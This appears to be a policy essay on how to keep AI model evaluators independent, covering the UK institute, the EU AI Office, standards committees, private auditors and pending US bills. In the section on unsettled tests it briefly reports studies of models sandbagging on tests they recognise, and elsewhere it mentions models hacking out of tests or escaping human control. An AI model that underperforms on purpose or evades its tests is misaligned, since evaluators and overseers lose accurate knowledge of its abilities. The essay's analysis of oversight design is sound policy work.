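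Two people run the AI Security Institute as equals. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, says that the chief research officer leads on science, while the director handles policy, national security and operations, advises ministers and deals with AI developers. This is a modest firewall, since the person who has to keep the companies cooperative does not lead the research, but it is incomplete because both are responsible for the institute's strategy and reputation. In August the institute named Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set it up, as director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

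Until recently, another senior post combined the roles more closely. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs. She had previously led governance work at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). As adviser, she answered directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Her task included helping Britain to "unlock the benefits" of AI, according to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

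Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so she still has a role in both testing and advising the government, though with less day-to-day control over testing. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. She had helped to direct the testing of AI companies' products while helping the government attract their investment. No one has reported that this dual role changed any of the institute's findings. It may have helped the institute gain influence within government, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

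The same overlap existed in the ministry. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, went on to oversee both the institute and "AI opportunities" (*Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). In February 2025, ministers used a single press release to announce that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name and that they had signed an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the technology ministry in July 2026 and merged most of it into the business department (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). If the institute moved too, it is now part of a department much like the US Commerce Department.

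The AI Security Institute differs most clearly from the American centre in that it publishes its findings. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. Another study, on the institute's website, found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has no legal duty to publish, however, so a government could end the practice without changing the law.

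The institute's letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 shows how well this can work when a minister welcomes the finding. The institute warned him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked for the letter to be published the next day, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* used it to support his call for an international agreement. He also repeated to a committee of MPs the institute's caveat that it remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Readers can check his speech against the letter. A harder test would be a letter saying that a company Burnham hoped would invest in Britain had built a dangerous model.

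### Losing access from abroad

The institute depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them, according to a *Politico* report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the office had made the request (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

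De Zoete told MPs that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations had the model. A senior American official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. The reason is plausible, since a model that can find flaws in American networks is sensitive.

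In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A firewall between British ministers and British testers could not have prevented the interruption, because the decision was up to American officials and companies.

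A legal right to demand models would give the institute more leverage over developers that want British customers, but the government had not proposed one that autumn. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on AI and society, said the government's new safety plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

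The institute should still answer to Parliament even if it is independent of ministers, and its record on this is weaker. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members were away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies. He was writing about the head of a research funding agency, but the institute hires from the same companies.

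### The European AI Office and its scientific panel

The European AI Office can require developers to give it access to their models. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the makers' duties, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

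The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, which also funds European AI and encourages companies to adopt it. The office is itself responsible for some of that promotion, and has had units for innovation as well as for safety and compliance. Its officials are career staff, but they work under a commissioner who wants Europe to have a bigger AI industry. The European Food Safety Authority, by contrast, is separate from the Commission.

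A scientific panel partly makes up for this. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. Their main power is to send the office a "qualified alert" about a model.

Suppose several panel members find that a model gives unusually good instructions for making a nerve agent. If they need data that only the developer has, they must ask the Commission to request it. The panel then sends the office a reasoned alert that identifies the developer and describes the facts. The Commission informs a board of member state representatives and decides whether to act.

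To investigate further, the office consults the board and opens an evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing, and can demand access to the model through its API or, if necessary, access to its source code. If the tests confirm a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

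At each of these stages the Act says that the Commission "may" act, so an alert gives the scientists a protected way to raise the alarm but does not guarantee a test. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish the alert or its reasons for doing nothing. The same Commission negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. A commissioner could drop an alert to protect a trade deal without changing what the panel wrote.

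European evaluators still need developers' help in setting up a model, but they can ask for it without having to accept a refusal.

### Who writes the standards

Committees make some of the most important technical choices earlier, when they decide what a test should involve. The AI Act requires software for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, to be accurate and robust, but it leaves much of the detail to standards. A company that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

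CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, write these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The two organisations' boards appoint the committee's chair. National standards bodies send the experts and vote on the drafts. The experts' employers usually pay for their time. The committee doesn't test models, so it needs no access to them.

Companies can afford to send people to years of meetings, unlike most consumer groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee in January 2025 and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. The count does not cover how members argued or voted, and an engineer from a small medical software firm may disagree with one from Microsoft.

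The committee also needs what these people know. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants who have a disability, a test with 20 such applicants has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, while a test with 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Someone from a company that sells the program can tell the committee how hard it is to find 100 suitable test cases, but also has a reason to argue for 20.

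European law has some protection against this. The EU pays groups representing consumers and workers to take part, though they have no vote. A standard also has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked it and listed it in the EU's official journal. Time pressure makes such checks harder. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and that October CEN and CENELEC let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and skipped the usual final vote for drafts that passed an earlier vote. Outsiders have also had trouble reading the standards, because standards bodies normally sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to standards that form part of EU law.

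The American equivalent is looser. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium to help its AI institute develop guidelines, and more than 280 organisations joined, including developers, universities and civil society groups. Members contribute expertise, and companies can influence the text but don't vote on it. Staff paid by NIST write the guidelines, which are voluntary, and control the final wording.

It also leaves the agenda open to political control. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls that NIST's early plans included a working group on society and technology, which became one on safety and security. She had wanted all the groups to consider discrimination. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their expected work and added reducing "ideological bias". A new government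 may change research priorities, but the members had no say in this change despite their technical knowledge.

### Auditors whom developers choose

Private auditors could add far more testers than any of these public bodies employ. Their independence depends heavily on who hires them. In Gujarat, factories that chose and paid their own auditors got many false passes, and several of the new arrangements for AI also start with companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

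Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that six AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors, so presumably they also pay them and can replace them. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Because the designers' own intentions set the standard, this assessment is useful for a model that hacks its way out of a test, but much less useful for a model designed with too few safeguards.

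The companies may also get to write the wider rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the best engineers in the field. If it also approved the auditors, the companies would control both the standards and who checks compliance with them.

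Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can see a problem months before a finished model reaches a government laboratory. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants for a similar reason. The government employs those inspectors and the plant's owner cannot send them away, whereas an embedded AI evaluator has no such legal right to stay.

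Evaluators can more easily do without a developer's money than without access to its models. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates advanced models, has refused payment from developers for this work, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. A developer that disliked METR's findings could still stop inviting it to test models.

Laws so far have mostly let companies choose their own auditors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were in evaluating a new model, but it does not require developers to hire any. The European code of practice for general-purpose models goes further and expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, but the developers choose the evaluators and signing the code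 is optional.

The EU has stricter rules for auditors of large online platforms. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for a yearly audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. These rules limit what an auditor can gain by pleasing the platform, but the platform can still decline to rehire it.

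A draft American bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the US testing centre license and oversee private auditors. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress. Auditors would risk losing their licence as well as their client, much as Boeing's checkers once risked losing their individual FAA appointments. Licensing would work only if the centre had enough staff to repeat some of the audits.

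Experience in New York City suggests that even a compulsory audit can achieve little if companies decide whether they need one. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted one. The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and the law lets employers judge whether their software counts.

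## What a firewall can and cannot do for an AI evaluator

New York lets employers judge for themselves whether they need an audit. Developers of advanced AI in the United States and Britain have a similar choice, because they decide whether a government evaluator sees their models. A firewall can stop an official from rewriting a test report, but it can't make a company hand over a model for testing. Most of the other differences between AI testing and drug or aircraft review make a firewall less effective.

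### Access on the developer's terms

Even a cooperative developer chooses how much of a model to show evaluators. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring how thoroughly people have tested a model by multiplying each tester's hours by a score for independence and a score for access. Full access to the model's internals scores 1, permission to retrain it scores 0.7, and an ordinary connection with no view of the internals scores 0.2. For equally independent teams, 1,000 hours through the ordinary connection count the same as 200 hours with full access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but they illustrate how a developer can weaken a finding by limiting access, without asking anyone to change it.

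Evaluators could at least record the access they received. If every report listed what the developer had provided and what it had refused, readers would know how far to trust a reassuring result, and a developer could not cut back evaluators' access without the public finding out. The American centre probably needs no new law to do this, although a developer could require it to keep the access confidential as a condition of their agreement.

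### Findings that nobody has to act on

An American AI developer needs no licence to release a model, so there is usually no official decision to compare with the evaluators' findings, as there is when the EPA sets a soot limit. A firewall can keep the evaluators' report honest, but the developer can still ignore the report.

Evaluators have some protection while their findings lack legal force, because people gain little by changing them. If a law let a bad result block a release, that result could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales, and evaluators would face more pressure. Congress should therefore build the firewall before it gives the findings legal force, or at least do both in the same law.

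### Unsettled tests and changing models

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 per cent of its attempts. Evaluators who allow one attempt per network will report a success rate of 5 per cent. If they allow 20 independent attempts, the model will get in at least once about 64 per cent of the time. Both reports would be accurate, but the second better reflects the risk from a criminal who can keep trying. AI testing has few settled methods, so an official can choose the one-attempt test without appearing to depart from a standard and having to explain why.

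A written test plan limits this, as it would for the battery packs. But evaluators often learn what to look for only after seeing how a model behaves, and a rigid plan would stop them from following up on surprises. A better rule would let only the evaluators add tests during the work and require them to record the date and reason for each.

Some errors have nothing to do with officials or companies. Mehta cites studies in which advanced models underperformed on tests they recognised, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Rules about who may contact an evaluator can't correct this. Evaluators need better methods, and often deeper access to the model.

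Developers also update their models almost weekly, according to Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If a full evaluation takes 30 days, the report may describe a version that the developer has since updated four times. Most updates are minor, but someone must decide which ones need new tests. The developer knows the most about the updates, so an evaluator would depend on its description of them, as the FAA depended on Boeing's description of MCAS.

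Ball proposes overseeing the whole company, including its research practices and internal safety procedures, so that oversight doesn't lapse with each new version. This seems right for a product that keeps changing. But it would also bring evaluators into constant contact with the company's staff, and contact rules are hardest to apply when people talk every day.

### Secret results

Most firewalls work partly by letting outsiders compare documents, and classification prevents that. An official with the power to classify a report can suppress it without changing it. Instead, the evaluators could write a public version, and a security officer outside the chain of command could remove specific passages and state how many were removed. The public might then learn that a model had completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks on hospital networks, when its predecessor had completed 5, without learning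 which flaws the model had exploited.

Some delay is still reasonable while hospitals fix their systems, but the law should limit it, because officials can always find another reason to wait.

### Influence before the test begins

A few companies employ most of the people who have built advanced models. Suppose eight of an agency's twelve evaluators once worked for leading developers, three of them for the same one. If those three must stay out of tests on their former employer's models, nine evaluators remain. If the agency also excludes everyone who worked for a competitor, only four remain. The stricter rule has some logic, since a former employee of one company might be too hard on its rival, but it would leave a small agency with too few evaluators.

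Companies can also influence what politicians ask evaluators to look for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The table shows the most common channels of influence and the number of interviews in which experts identified each one.

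| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as proposing which risks matter or how to measure them | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control of information, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

A firewall around test reports does little to block the two most common channels of industry influence. Companies use these channels mainly to sway legislators and senior officials, who then decide what the evaluators will study. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than the government does.

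Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. The sample was small, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts also cover only how many interviews included an expert identifying a channel as important, so they don't measure how well the channel works.

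Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access to policymakers for civil society groups, and procedural safeguards. Firewalls are mainly a procedural safeguard. In-house expertise probably matters more than a firewall for a testing body, because evaluators who need a company to explain the results of their own tests are not independent of it, however well the law protects them.

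*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture policy. But its data exclude private meetings, which some experts in the earlier study named as a way companies influence policy.

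*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked at news coverage of major AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the paper identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are a good source for cataloguing methods, but they can't show how common each one is or whether it changed a rule.

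*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulating in haste risks capture, because lawmakers who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. This is a good reason for a government to hire its own experts before it writes detailed rules, but a weaker reason to put off testing, since testing is one of the ways a government gains expertise.

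### Seven designs and their costs

Governments could strengthen an AI evaluator in at least seven ways. Each would prevent a particular failure, at some cost in information or speed.

| Design | Failure it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A minister changes the evaluator's purpose or closes it | Only the legislature can update duties that have become obsolete |
| Fixed-term head | A director loses the job within days, or the post stays empty | A director whose knowledge is out of date stays on |
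| Compulsory access | A developer withholds its next model after a bad result | Developers volunteer less help and may go to court |
| Separate liaison office | The person who signs the report must also keep the company happy | Technical questions may take longer to reach evaluators |
| Publication deadline with a classified annex | Officials hold back a report indefinitely | Evaluators may have to cut work short |
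| Reports to the legislature | The government buries an unwelcome finding | Evaluators spend time on briefings, and more people learn secrets |
| Pooled funding | A developer threatens to stop paying | Developers may bargain over deadlines together |

Compulsory access matters most, because the other six achieve little if the evaluator has no model to test. It works best when the law specifies the kind of access, since a developer could otherwise comply by offering the same connection it offers the public. The European Commission can already compel access, including to source code where necessary.

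A fixed term would be harder to enforce in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president may be able to remove the head of a testing body even if a statute forbids it, although the Court left more room to protect the heads of bodies that only investigate and inform. A fixed term would still make an early removal conspicuous, and a deadline for naming a successor would discourage long vacancies. A term of two or three years may be enough in a field that changes so quickly.

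Mehta illustrates one way to separate liaison from testing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would receive companies' reports and handle the legal side, while the testing centre did the technical work. A practical drawback is that, according to Ball, Congress has not given the bureau enough money to do its job. Engineers at the company and the centre would also need to keep talking directly and log their calls.

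Mehta would also let developers' technical staff take turns serving in the groups that respond to dangerous findings, as long as they step aside in certain cases. For models that may escape human control, he wants the group to be independent of the company that submitted the report. Including developers' staff on these terms keeps useful knowledge in the groups at a fairly small risk.

Pooled funding worked for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it may work less well for AI. With equal contributions, each of the 473 factories in that experiment would have supplied about 0.2 per cent of the fund, whereas each of five AI developers would supply 20 per cent, enough for an evaluator to notice if one threatened to leave. The contribution would therefore have to be a compulsory levy at a rate set in law. Taxpayers' money avoids this problem, but it gives politicians the same leverage through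 the budget.

A publication deadline should run from the model's release, because officials could avoid a deadline tied to the report's completion by keeping the report in draft. The full version, including the classified annex, could go to senior legislators from both parties on the same day, so that no single committee chair could suppress it. Legislators can also pressure evaluators, as they did over Menaflex, so they should receive the report only after the evaluators have signed it.

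### The bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would adopt parts of these designs, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The bill that has advanced furthest would write the American testing centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, at least double what Congress appropriated for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising this to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a spending ceiling under House rules.

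Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him calling it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create its own agency. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that Congress should give the centre a legal basis but wanted it to concentrate on standards. The law's wording matters because making standards the centre's main duty would protect the office but weaken its testing.

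A similar Senate bill, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in February, would also require audits of the centre's temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk. The audits would be a useful safeguard if any fellows came from AI companies.

The House bill only asks for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A longer draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for three years. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, Defense or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote growth.

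None of these departments is neutral. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the Defense Department uses their models, and the State Department might want to protect a negotiation. A move within Commerce would not remove the conflict with the department's growth mission, and the centre could lose the support of NIST's measurement scientists. A separate agency would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would take time to build and its budget would be easy to cut.

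Congress is also considering private auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and wanted to combine the separate bills for a full House vote in December.

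The longer draft would also impose a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, its most contested provision. Illinois passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that federal law would override frontier safety laws in Illinois, California and New York. If the federal audits were weaker, the package could reduce outside checks on some developers.

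The American AI Security Act goes furthest. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

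This bill would make access compulsory and give the findings a decision to inform. Its weak point is the 60-day deadline, after which a model could be released even if the review were unfinished. At the FDA, a drug does not reach the market just because the reviewers are late. Under this bill, a president who wanted a model released could leave the NSA's reviewers too short of staff to finish in time, and nobody would need to change or override a finding.

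A smaller proposal from House Republicans, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board similar to the body that investigates air accidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board could not make rules, and its findings would not make anyone liable, so companies would have less reason to hide what went wrong. But it would start work only after an incident, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

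The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that later that month Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer draft before the new Congress opened on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

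Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for laws on the safety of advanced models and sees support in both parties. The law firm also warns that divided government makes the outcome uncertain. President Trump can veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Putting the centre into law seems most likely to succeed because it has support from both parties and from Kratsios. Compulsory testing would be harder to pass, since Trump's June order ruled out any mandatory licence.

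### The case for private evaluators

Ball argues that a central government regulator is the wrong institution for advanced AI. He would let the government authorise several competing private bodies to check developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to join would receive protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models.

His political argument is broader than the usual worry about AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media firms may all lose business to AI, and each could lobby a single powerful regulator for restrictions. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. This argument is strong against an agency that decides how people may use AI, but weaker against a body that only measures what models can do, because a hospital lobby, for example, has little to gain from a test of a model's hacking ability.

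Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, and the American centre's small budget supports that doubt. He doubts that government would adopt new technology fast enough to keep up. Companies may refuse to share secrets with an agency that could use them in a prosecution. Ball concedes that the British and American institutes have hired able people.

The main objection is that developers could join whichever private body was easiest on them. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the pollution audits in Gujarat show how strong the temptation is. The protection from lawsuits makes this risk more serious, because people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model would lose one way to hold its developer accountable.

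Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the government a larger role. It would set the results it wanted, license private regulators that could achieve them, and audit their performance. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would keep control over questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, while private regulators competed to develop better technical methods. Clark works for Anthropic, which would presumably have to hire a regulator under this system.

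This plan suits frequent harms. A government can count the fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system approves and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly. It is harder to judge a regulator by results when the harm is a rare disaster. If a careless regulator let its clients run a combined 1 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe, it would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to examine the regulator's methods and repeat some of its tests, which would require skilled evaluators of its own, with much the same protections.

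Gottheimer objects on more practical grounds that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of clearances is an obstacle for tests that involve secret methods of attack, but much testing doesn't require clearances.

### The government as a threat

A government may want to know about dangerous abilities in order to use them, as well as to protect the public, which is the motive many proposals assume. If it sees every advanced model first, it will learn which ones are best at surveillance or breaking into computers. A firewall can't prevent that, because even entirely honest findings would give the government this information. The American AI Security Act would give compulsory access to the NSA, whose work includes intelligence gathering.

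A president could also use the power to delay releases against a company he disliked. The White House's feud with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. Ball observes that people with very different politics doubt whether any group should have complete control over such a powerful technology. His fear that an agency might use companies' secrets against them applies as much to a hostile administration as to an overzealous regulator.

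The danger would remain even if evaluators refused to test models, since security agencies can buy them or sign their own agreements with developers. A law could instead give a civilian evaluator access to models, allow it to use them only for testing, and require it to log every test for an outside inspector to check. These rules would slow the evaluators down, so they would need a separate, quick route for urgent warnings, such as telling a power company about a flaw in its software.

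Giving an independent private evaluator its own access to each model would provide another safeguard. Neither the government nor the developer would then control the only account of what the model can do. The two evaluators would have to work separately, because officials or a company could steer a joint report as easily as a report by one evaluator. But adding a second evaluator would give more people access to a dangerous model before its release, which would make theft easier.
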